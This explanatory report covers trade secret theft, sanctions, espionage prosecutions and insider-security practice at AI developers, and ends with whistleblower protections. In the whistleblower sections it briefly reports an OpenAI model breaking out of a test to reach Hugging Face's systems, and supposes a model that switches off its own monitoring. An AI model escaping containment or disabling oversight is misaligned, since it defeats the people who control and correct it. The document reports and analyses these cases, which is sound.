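The order against Li was the quickest success in the table, but it recovered no money. Chung's sentence is the harshest penalty on an individual, even though prosecutors couldn't show that the charged documents had reached anyone. The size of a penalty depends at least as much on who imposes it, and under what law, as on the harm to the owner.

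### Why Boeing had so much to lose

Boeing lost the most when its customer, the Air Force, took away launches worth about $1 billion without waiting for a court to rule. A court could have ordered Boeing to pay Lockheed, but it had no power to move the Air Force's satellites to a different rocket.

An agency can suspend a supplier before any court has ruled if the agency has adequate evidence of serious misconduct and thinks the government needs immediate protection. The supplier can contest the decision afterwards. A suspension normally applies across the whole executive branch, although existing contracts usually continue.

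In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Losing one would be embarrassing, but these companies earn most of their money from private customers. Boeing's rocket business was more vulnerable because the commercial launch market it had counted on never appeared. The closest equivalent today is a company that sells mainly to armed forces, such as Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons and the software that runs them. For such a company, a 20-month suspension like Boeing's could be worse than any fine.

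The Air Force also had an unusually strong reason to act because Boeing had interfered with a competition the Air Force was running. An AI developer that obtained a rival's confidential bid for a military contract would be doing almost exactly what Boeing did, and the agency could reverse the award. If the developer instead used a rival's stolen data mixture to improve a consumer chatbot, there would be no award to reverse. An agency could still suspend the developer for dishonesty, but only if it decided that a dispute between two private companies made the developer an unfit supplier.

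The government's own needs also affect whether it can stop buying from a company, as they did when the Air Force went on buying Boeing's rockets. An agency that can choose among four AI developers can more easily drop one, unless it has built its systems around that developer's model. Losing government contracts would not affect a start-up in Shanghai that has no American contracts.

### The sanctions on Ding's company and its investors

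On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with Ding. It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a law signed in January 2023 that is aimed at foreigners involved in significant thefts of American trade secrets. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) gives the reason for each choice:

- Zhisuan, Ding's company, had knowingly engaged in the theft or benefited from it.
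- MiraclePlus, the start-up investor, had supported the theft by giving Zhisuan its first funding in exchange for a share of the company.
- Two MiraclePlus funds and a company owned by one of them had links of ownership or control with MiraclePlus.

Rongshu, the Beijing company that had offered Ding a job while he was copying files, is not among the five.

The sanctions freeze any assets the five entities have within US jurisdiction and bar Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or debt. The Treasury's listing for one of the funds, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), prohibits all transactions with it except importing goods and restricts loans from American banks. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026), the Treasury gave people until 19 January 2027 to wind down dealings with MiraclePlus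 and its affiliates, but gave no such period for Zhisuan.

The sanctions do not contradict Judge Vince Chhabria's decision two months earlier to acquit Ding of economic espionage. The 2023 law covers significant thefts that threaten national security, foreign policy or the economy, and does not require a government beneficiary. The officials also did not have to persuade a jury. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing Ding's acquittal, so the Ninth Circuit may still rule on the espionage charges.

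Timing mattered here, as it did in Ding's trial. The State Department had to find that Zhisuan took part in or benefited from a theft on or after 5 January 2023. Ding copied files from May 2022 to May 2023, so the law covers some of the copying.

MiraclePlus is in the most uncomfortable position because, as EconoTimes points out, the finding that it funded Zhisuan does not establish that it took anything from Google. In a lawsuit, Google would have had to prove what MiraclePlus knew about the files. Instead, MiraclePlus must now persuade the US government to remove it from the list, or challenge the decision in an American court, where judges usually defer to officials on national security. The sanctions may make other Chinese investors ask where a founder's technology came from, but they may also make them wary of any founder who has worked at an American AI company, including those who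 took nothing.

China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition", said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, and promised unspecified "necessary measures". An American company with business in China therefore has to consider the risk of retaliation if it asks for sanctions, a risk it would not face if it sued a rival in San Francisco.

According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), the State Department described the sanctions as mandatory for foreigners who engage in or benefit from such thefts. In practice, officials have a lot of discretion because they decide which thefts to investigate and which foreigners to name. They did not use the law for three years. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes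 the first case, in February 2026, against the Russian Sergey Zelenyuk, his company Operation Zero and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

The sanctions did not require proof of a benefit to a foreign government. In another AI case, prosecutors chose a charge that requires neither a foreign beneficiary nor a trade secret.

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), on about 30 September 2026 staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier, and its contents were encrypted. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product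 plans and dealings with the government. Cameras had recorded Alfozan nearby on several dates, though he had no permission to use the room.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the rest of the complaint. On 5 October, after OpenAI had discovered the recorder, Alfozan allegedly entered the room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day he allegedly left a bag in another room, where security staff opened it and found his wallet, identification and a second, similar recorder. Prosecutors also say he had used a workplace tool to look up OpenAI's meeting rooms and calendars. He allegedly used his wife's chatbot account to ask how to build a device that records continuously, starts when people speak and encrypts what it saves.

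FBI agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept private conversations, and faces up to five years in prison. Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case, has set the trial for 20 January 2027, according to *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI has said it found no proof that Alfozan took source code or customer data.

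To convict him, prosecutors have to show that he deliberately used or tried to use the recorder to capture conversations whose participants reasonably expected privacy. They don't have to show that the executives discussed a trade secret that week, that OpenAI had protected it properly, or that anyone was going to receive the recording. Because an attempt is enough, they may not need to decrypt the device. OpenAI also doesn't have to explain its research plans to a jury to prove that they were secret.

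The disadvantage of the charge is that it covers only part of what officials suspect. When announcing the arrest, FBI Director Kash Patel linked the recorder to OpenAI's most advanced technology, and Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton mentioned "foreign threats". Prosecutors then relied heavily on Alfozan's Saudi connections to argue that he might flee. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) describes their claim that a member of the Saudi royal family had been recruiting him by WhatsApp for an AI project. The Saudi consulate also offered to help pay his bail. Judge Alex Tse, who handled bail, called the offer a "blank check" and kept him in jail.

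On 24 November Tse changed his mind and allowed Alfozan to leave jail on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence had told Tse that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade secret theft or of work as a foreign agent. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that prosecutors said the defence had no basis for assuming the investigation was over. The next day they asked the court to send Alfozan back to jail. A hearing was expected on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, but its result is unclear.

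A job offer from a Saudi royal is weak evidence of spying. It could be a motive for collecting an employer's secrets, but foreign governments openly recruit AI engineers, and many engineers want to go home eventually. The offer is more relevant to whether Alfozan would come back for his trial.

Prosecutors had a more direct foreign connection in an earlier case, described in the Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged*. They charged two former Twitter employees and another man with acting as illegal agents of Saudi Arabia, alleging that the men had passed information about Twitter users to Saudi officials. That charge requires proof of the foreign connection but not of a trade secret. The Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* describes an indictment of three engineers accused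 of taking secrets from Google and other companies and moving confidential data to places including Iran. It lists charges of theft of trade secrets, attempted theft, conspiracy and obstruction of justice, so prosecutors did not have to prove that the engineers meant to help the Iranian government.

It is sensible for prosecutors to charge the crime that is easiest to prove, as long as the sentence reflects that crime and not the one they suspect. If Chhabria's court convicts Alfozan of secretly recording colleagues, prosecutors will have proved a serious breach of privacy, but not espionage unless they also bring evidence of it.

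### The argument for prosecuting

Almost every victim of trade secret theft can sue, so the Justice Department's manual says that turning down cases for that reason alone would defeat the purpose of the Economic Espionage Act. It tells prosecutors to consider how well a civil suit would work, along with whether a foreign government was involved, how much economic harm the theft caused and whether a prosecution would deter others.

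The argument for prosecution is strongest when a state is behind the theft. A private rival that has to pay damages may conclude that stealing was a bad investment, but a government that wants a technology for strategic reasons may be happy to pay, and its companies can ignore an American judgment if they own nothing in the United States. The engineer is often the only person an American court can reach, and prison is a more credible threat than damages the engineer can't pay.

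Foley's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* makes a similar case for sanctions, but it includes criminal enforcement among the older methods that often fail when the people who carry out or benefit from a theft are overseas. The Pangang case supports this. Prosecutors were able to imprison Walter Liew in California, but they spent 14 years trying to convict his state-owned customers and then gave up. A prosecution can punish an engineer who works for a foreign state with little effect on the state. Sanctions may reach the foreign company, but only if it needs American money, banks or customers.

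### The China Initiative and Anming Hu

In November 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative to prioritise cases of trade secret theft and espionage linked to China. The initiative also led to charges against university scientists who had allegedly hidden their Chinese jobs or funding. Critics argued that prosecutors treated poor paperwork as spying and singled out people of Chinese descent.

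The critics' best-known example is Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville. According to *Judge Acquits Nanotechnologist as Pressure Mounts on DOJ China Initiative* (Thomas, 2021), the FBI began investigating Hu in 2018 on suspicion of economic espionage and of secretly joining a Chinese talent programme. The suspicions proved unfounded, but instead of closing the case, investigators turned to his research for NASA. Congress had barred NASA from funding collaborations with China, and prosecutors charged Hu with fraud and false statements for failing to disclose a part-time job at the Beijing University of Technology, which paid about $4,700 a month when he worked there.

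Anming Hu's trial in June 2021 ended without a verdict because the jurors could not agree. According to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* (2021), the FBI admitted at the trial that it had watched him for two years after he refused to spy for the US government. Prosecutors planned to try him again, but in September Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted him. Hu had told his NASA contacts about some of his Chinese collaborations, but staff at the university and a NASA laboratory removed them from his application. NASA also got the research it paid for. By the time he was acquitted, Hu, a Canadian citizen, had lost his job and his permission to work in the United States.

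Hu's case is a warning about investigations more than about trade secret prosecutions, since nobody charged him with taking a secret. It shows how easily investigators who have failed to prove espionage can go looking for another offence. The same risk exists in Alfozan's case, but if the allegations against him are true, planting the recorder was wrong whoever he was working for. Hu's alleged offence, by contrast, seemed serious mainly because investigators had first suspected him of something else.

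The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who announced the decision, said he had found no sign that prosecutors had acted out of racial bias, but accepted that grouping the cases under China's name had created a harmful impression of bias. Prosecutors continued to bring similar cases, including Ding's.

### What the disparity studies found

The most detailed evidence about ethnic disparity comes from *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018), by the law professor Andrew Kim. Kim randomly sampled 136 cases brought under the Economic Espionage Act between 1997 and 2015 and used the names of the 187 individual defendants to estimate their ethnicity.

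| Kim's measure | Chinese names | Western names |
|---|---|---|
| Average sentence after conviction | 25 months | 11 months |
| Defendants never proved guilty of espionage, theft or another serious crime | 21% | 11% |

People with Chinese names made up 17% of the defendants before 2009 and 52% from 2009 on. In 2021 Kim and the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, extended the research to 276 defendants in 190 cases up to 2020. They concluded that as many as one in three Asian Americans accused under the Act might have been falsely accused.

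The rise in Chinese defendants does not by itself prove bias. Nobody knows how many people of each background steal trade secrets, because most thefts probably go undetected. If China's government and companies sought more American technology after 2009, even fair prosecutors would have charged more people with links to China. But prosecutors would also have charged more if the FBI had looked harder at Chinese engineers, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

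The difference in sentences has a similar weakness. Stealing a secret worth $50 million brings a longer sentence than stealing one worth $50,000, and economic espionage has a higher maximum sentence than ordinary trade secret theft. A fair comparison would match defendants who took secrets of similar value for similar reasons, which is hard with so few cases.

The figures on unproven charges are more troubling, because the higher failure rate for people with Chinese names suggests that investigators accused them on weaker evidence. If investigators applied the same standard to everyone, roughly the same share of cases should fail in each group. But the numbers are small. Even if half of the original 187 defendants had Chinese names, 21% of them would be only about 20 people. A failed case also doesn't always mean the defendant was innocent, since prosecutors sometimes drop charges because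 witnesses are abroad or the owner doesn't want to reveal the secret in court.

In 2021, journalists at MIT Technology Review identified 77 China Initiative cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. The Justice Department had never defined what counted as a China Initiative case, so the journalists had to build their own list, and a different list would give somewhat different percentages. A programme about China could be expected to charge mostly people with Chinese connections, so the more useful finding is that a campaign against stolen secrets spent much of its effort on other offences.

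### Evidence on deterrence

No study appears to have measured whether prosecutions under the Act reduce theft. Measuring this would be hard because researchers would need to know how many thefts happen, including those nobody discovers. A rise in prosecutions could mean more theft or better detection.

Individual cases are weak evidence of whether prosecution deters theft. Chung and Liew had both received long sentences by the time Ding began copying Google's files in 2022, and the publicity did not stop him. But there are no court records of the engineers who thought about copying files and decided against it.

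Criminologists studying other crimes generally find that people respond more to the chance of being caught than to the length of the sentence. If that holds for engineers, expecting their downloads to be noticed quickly will deter them more than a longer maximum prison term. Google didn't notice Ding's early uploads until seven months after the last of them, whereas xAI says it noticed Li's copying in 17 days.

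There is better evidence that prosecutions frighten people who have done nothing wrong. In a survey that Yu Xie and colleagues published in 2023, 72% of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities did not feel safe as researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The scientists chose whether to answer, so the most worried may be overrepresented, and many who have thought about leaving may stay. But the harm to AI developers could be large. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had a first degree from a Chinese university, slightly more than had one from an American university. If a few hundred of them moved to China, they could legally take far more know-how in their general skills than Ding took in files.

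Prosecution is easiest to justify when there is evidence of copying and the engineer is likely to leave the country or has a foreign state as a customer. When an engineer has moved between two American companies and returned the files, a court order and a civil suit are usually enough. A foreign job offer or a trip home is a reason to examine the server logs, but prosecutors should not bring charges unless the logs show evidence of wrongdoing.

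## Managing hiring and departures at an AI developer

Engineers may bring a rival's secrets when they join an AI developer and take the developer's secrets when they leave. OpenAI is facing both problems. It is defending a lawsuit by Apple and has countersued, according to *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit* (Hines, 2026). Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports lawyers' view that AI companies are turning to such suits because they compete fiercely for engineers and have few other ways to protect their technology. Routine precautions cost much less than a lawsuit and leave records that help the company if it ends up in court.

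### Hiring from a rival

| Step | Reason | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Tell candidates in writing to bring no files, code, devices or account access from an earlier employer | People often keep old work out of habit, and the message shows what the company asked for | A candidate offers to show old work, or a recruiter moves the conversation to a private app |
| Limit what interviewers may ask | An interviewer who asks for a secret may make the company liable for inducement | Interview notes contain a rival's settings or the names of its unreleased projects |
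| Have new hires certify that they have kept nothing | They have to check before they start, and the company can dismiss anyone who lied | Someone signs without checking, or a rival's file turns up later |
| Quarantine any rival's files that appear | The company avoids using a secret that it now has reason to know about | Colleagues have opened, forwarded or deleted the files |

The written instruction should go out with the recruiter's first message. If OpenAI's dates are right, Xuechen Li copied xAI's code three days before he had an offer, so a warning in the offer letter would have come too late.

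Counihan and colleagues recommend certifications for new hires, but a signed certification is weak evidence by itself. Linwei Ding signed a statement that he had deleted Google's files when he still had them. Certifications are more useful with honest people who have forgotten what they kept, so the form should list specific places to check, such as personal cloud storage, old phones and messaging apps. Anyone who finds something should ask a lawyer how to return it, because quietly deleting it may destroy evidence.

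Interviewers can avoid most of the risk by giving every candidate the same invented problem. They might show a graph of errors from a made-up training run and ask what the candidate would try next. This tests general skill without drawing on the old employer's work. If a candidate starts to describe something that sounds confidential, the interviewer should stop them and make a note of the interruption.

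Suppose a company discovers that a new hire's work laptop automatically copied a former employer's configuration file from a personal folder. The company should block access to the file and keep a sealed copy. Its researchers should not look at the file, since they could not forget what they read. An outside lawyer can identify the owner, check whether anyone used the contents, and arrange the file's return. Meanwhile, the new hire should work on something unrelated.

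### Access, logs and storage

Employees should have access only to what their current work requires. A researcher who tests a model's safety needs to run the model but rarely needs to copy its weights or read the recipe for its training data. Narrow access limits what one person can take and shortens the list of people to question when something is taken. Ding's lawyers were able to argue that more than 160,000 people could open many of Google's documents. To keep access narrow, developers need to remove employees' old permissions when they change teams.

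Logs should record which file someone copied, when, and where it went. Someone should review them, since unread logs are of little use until after a theft. AI developers should store weights and source code separately, with different permissions, so that one compromised account does not give access to both. Emergency permissions that are still active months later are a common sign that this separation has failed.

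### What AI developers promise about insiders

In October 2024, Anthropic published unusually specific security plans, which it described as non-binding. It said it would restrict access to training techniques and settings by role, require more than one person to approve access to model weights, and collect security logs in one place. It also planned an insider-threat programme that would encourage staff to report risks, and regular sweeps of its offices for surveillance equipment. The recorder that staff found in an OpenAI conference room in 2026 shows why such sweeps are worthwhile.

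In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard, which was meant to prevent the theft of model weights. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. "Sophisticated" is a misleading word here, because the policy applied it to anyone who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights, whatever their skill. Those employees are the best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic could still apply controls to them, but the standard did not require the controls to stop them. That is probably realistic, but it means ASL-3 cannot be relied on to stop a trusted engineer working for a foreign government.

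Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, no longer builds its recommendations around these standards, though Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. The policy adds a plan to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends safeguards that would prevent even malicious employees with the greatest access from gaining significant help in causing a catastrophe, which would mean controls on everyone up to the chief executive. But this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. The policy also focuses on catastrophic harm, so it offers little protection against a researcher who remembers a training method and uses it at a rival.

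OpenAI has tightened its controls too. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had limited sensitive projects to approved staff, installed fingerprint locks on some rooms and blocked internet connections that nobody had specifically approved. Outsiders can do little to check how well either company's measures work.

### When an engineer leaves

| Step | Reason | Sign that it has failed |
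|---|---|---|
| Preserve logs and suspend automatic deletion | Evidence can disappear within weeks | The IT department has already wiped the laptop for its next user |
| Review what the person opened and copied | They can still explain or return it | Nobody follows up a large transfer that had no work purpose |
| Hold an exit interview | The person learns which projects remain confidential and says where company material might be | Their answers conflict with the logs |
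| Collect devices | A laptop may hold files and still connect to the network | The returned devices do not match the company's list |
| Close every account | Former employees should not be able to get back in | An account shows activity after the person's last day |

Many companies check the logs only when they become suspicious, and by then a departing employee's laptop may have been given to someone else. Preserving the evidence first takes little effort, and the company can delete it later if nothing is wrong.

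A device missed when an employee leaves can become central to a lawsuit. *Apple adds more allegations to its trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI* (Washenko, 2026) reports Apple's claim that a laptop proves a former employee used its files for OpenAI. Accounts with AI tools also belong on the list of things to check at departure. Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move* describes a suit by Dorsia, a hospitality company, against a former engineer. Dorsia alleges that he used a Claude account the company paid for to plan his move to a competitor, and ignored the chatbot's warnings that he would be "toast" if he took confidential information.

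The review should go back further than the person's last few weeks. Ding finished his first series of uploads almost eight months before he resigned, so a 90-day review would have missed it. For the most sensitive files, the company should check the whole period the person had access.

Counihan and colleagues also advise closer monitoring of important employees who are selling shares, interviewing elsewhere or hinting that they may resign. xAI says Li copied its files on the day he received the last of the money for his shares, which fits this pattern. But most employees who sell shares don't steal files. Suppose 500 employees sell, two of them plan to take files, and the monitoring system wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Even if it flags both of those two, it will also flag about 25 innocent people. The company should therefore examine the logs more closely after an alert before accusing anyone.

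Researchers who leave will still remember secret work, whatever the exit procedure. In an exit interview, the company can name the projects and methods it considers secret, which makes it harder for the person to claim later that they did not know these were secret. But a demand never to use "anything learned here" would also cover general skills, so a court would be unlikely to enforce it.

### Responding to a suspected transfer

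The company that lost the files should secure the evidence before confronting anyone. xAI says Li changed the password to an important account on the day it demanded its files back. Copying the logs and closing the person's access at the same time reduces the risk of such interference. The company should then look for innocent explanations, such as an automatic backup, before calling the transfer a theft.

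A company that has received a rival's files must also preserve everything, including material that makes it look bad. Its investigators should not report to the team under suspicion. They need to search shared drives, messages and code as well as the new hire's desk, and ask everyone who received a file whether they passed it on.

The first report to the former employer should state what the company has not yet checked. Boeing told Lockheed in 1999 that it had found two documents, and was still handing over boxes four years later. The company could more safely write, "We have searched two employees' offices and found these documents. We have not yet searched the pricing team's files." It should also promise a correction by a stated date if it finds more. Full disclosure may invite a lawsuit, but a false reassurance can lead to an accusation that the company concealed one employee's misconduct.

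### Legal immunity for confidential reports

Controls that catch a thief can also catch a researcher trying to report a danger. Section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code (published by govinfo) gives immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidential reports to officials and lawyers, and in court documents filed under seal. An employee who sues over retaliation for such a report can also give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case, on similar conditions.

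Employers must give notice of the immunity in any contract with an employee that covers confidential information, or the contract must refer to a policy on reporting suspected violations. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833*, "employee" here includes contractors and consultants, and an employer that gives no notice cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that person under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. If a developer proved that a former engineer wilfully and maliciously caused it $10 million in losses, the lack of notice could cost it up to $20 million in extra damages, though it could still recover the $10 million.

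Winston & Strawn's *Immunity granted for first time under Defend Trade Secrets Act* describes a 2018 Pennsylvania case in which a dismissed manager sued for discrimination and her former employer counterclaimed that she had kept its trade secrets and disclosed some to her attorney. The court held that the Act's immunity covered the disclosure, which she had made under a court order. The ruling would be less helpful to someone who downloaded thousands of unrelated files in case they proved useful.

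The biggest gap for AI researchers is that the immunity covers only reports of suspected violations of law. A researcher who reveals a secret to warn the government that a developer is building something dangerous but legal cannot count on this immunity.

### Whistleblower law for AI staff

Immunity protects a person from liability for disclosing a secret, but it doesn't stop an employer from firing them. Whistleblower laws are meant to do that, but their coverage is patchy. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that most state laws protect only people who report legal violations, with New York an exception. It gives the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had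 warned the government beforehand.

| Law or proposal | What an employee may report | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A danger from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage; violations of the law itself | Protects only staff whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the US Senate in May 2025 | A "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security | Not yet law |
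| Amendment to the annual defence bill, proposed in June 2026 | Nearly the same dangers, with contractors protected too | Congress was still considering it in August 2026 |

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to California's AI bill narrowed which employees qualify for protection. The bill would probably not cover an engineer who builds data centres and happens to discover a dangerous experiment. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a suspected crime or regulatory violation, but not for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

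Researchers also need somewhere to report concerns. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) describes how the state's attorney general invited them to use a secure portal, anonymously if they wish. Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of its safety policy anonymously and choose among several recipients, and the company promises in the policy to protect them from retaliation. An internal channel is faster, but an employee who distrusts senior management may reasonably prefer to contact a government official.

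### Warning about danger or taking a method

A researcher who reports a danger and one who takes a training method to a rival may both copy confidential files and use encrypted messages. To tell them apart, an investigator should ask what each disclosed, who received it and what the recipient could do with it.

Suppose a researcher finds that a model switches off its own monitoring during tests. A useful warning would describe the test, the result and how managers responded. It would not need to include the model's data mixture or training settings, which a rival would want. If the danger comes from the training method, the researcher may have to describe the method, but can do so in confidence to an official or a lawyer instead of posting it online, where rivals could read it.

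In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the company had checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* adds that the company suspected them of leaking model designs.

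The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, 2026) reports that Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, so talking to outsiders was part of his work. Koch, Turner and Scorah help AI whistleblowers and are not neutral, but they make a good point that it is difficult to promise evaluators openness while punishing staff for talking to them.

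The public evidence is not enough to show who is right. Disappearing messages can hide a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it believes the three disclosed. Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked it to do so by 13 November.

Even if the company's suspicion were correct, sharing a design with a safety researcher would be different from selling it to a competitor. Theft under section 1832 requires an intent to benefit someone economically, which a person giving a safety warning normally lacks. A civil claim for misappropriation does not require that intent, and neither does a dismissal for breaking company rules. Developers can prevent some of these disputes by writing down which evaluators staff may talk to, about what, and on which apps. Someone outside the leak investigation should also review any decision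 to dismiss anyone who has raised safety concerns.

### Exit agreements that restrict speech

A non-disparagement clause in an exit agreement can silence a former employee without protecting any secret, because it forbids criticism even when that criticism is based entirely on public facts. A confidentiality clause, by contrast, covers particular information.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement even though he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues say OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns. Senator Chuck Grassley's office makes a similar complaint in *Support grows for AI Whistleblower Protection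 Act*, saying that severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage reports to the government.

In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises that any non-disparagement clause it offers will not prevent people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists. The second promise is important because if a clause is secret, the public cannot tell whether a former employee is silent by choice. A developer can protect its training methods by naming them in a confidentiality agreement, without restricting a departing researcher's opinions.

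### Research on non-competes and secrecy

Developers in California cannot use non-competes, but those in many other states can. Economists have studied the effects mainly by comparing states before and after a change in the law.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) | Inventors in Michigan, which accidentally legalised non-competes in 1985, with inventors in states that still did not enforce them | Job moves fell by about 8% in relative terms |
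| Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022) | Technology workers in Hawaii before and after a 2015 ban, with workers elsewhere | Job moves rose by 11% and new hires' pay by 4% |
| Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) | Patenting in states that made non-competes easier or harder to enforce | A typical move towards stricter enforcement cut patenting by 16–19% over ten years |

The first two results are fairly strong evidence that non-competes keep technical workers in their jobs. California's reputation for job-hopping is harder to attribute to its ban on non-competes alone. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) used monthly survey data on college-educated men and found that those in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers about 40% more often than average. Rates were also high in California's other computer clusters, but not in its other industries, which the ban also covered.

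The effect on innovation is less certain because patents are an imperfect measure of it, especially in AI, where developers keep many of their best methods secret. Non-competes may also benefit employers. Jessica Jeffers (2024) combined LinkedIn job histories with changes in state law and found that stricter enforcement of non-competes reduced departures and the creation of new companies, but led existing knowledge-intensive companies to invest more. A developer may be more willing to fund a long research project if its staff can't take the results to a rival halfway through.

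Evidence is mixed on whether stronger trade secret law encourages innovation. Ivan Png (2017) found that stronger state trade secret laws were associated with higher research spending at large and high-technology companies. But Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018) studied states that adopted inevitable disclosure, the doctrine California rejects, and found that inventors there were less innovative, as measured by their patents, than inventors elsewhere. They found little sign that fewer job moves were the cause. Their results instead fitted the explanation that inventors have less reason to show other employers how good they are when it is harder to change jobs.

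None of these studies focused on AI researchers or measured what happens when a company hides projects from its own staff. Such secrecy could slow research if one team unknowingly repeats another's failed experiment. If each experiment cost $500,000, ten repeats would cost $5 million. A developer should therefore restrict access to the few methods a rival would most want and let its researchers share the rest.
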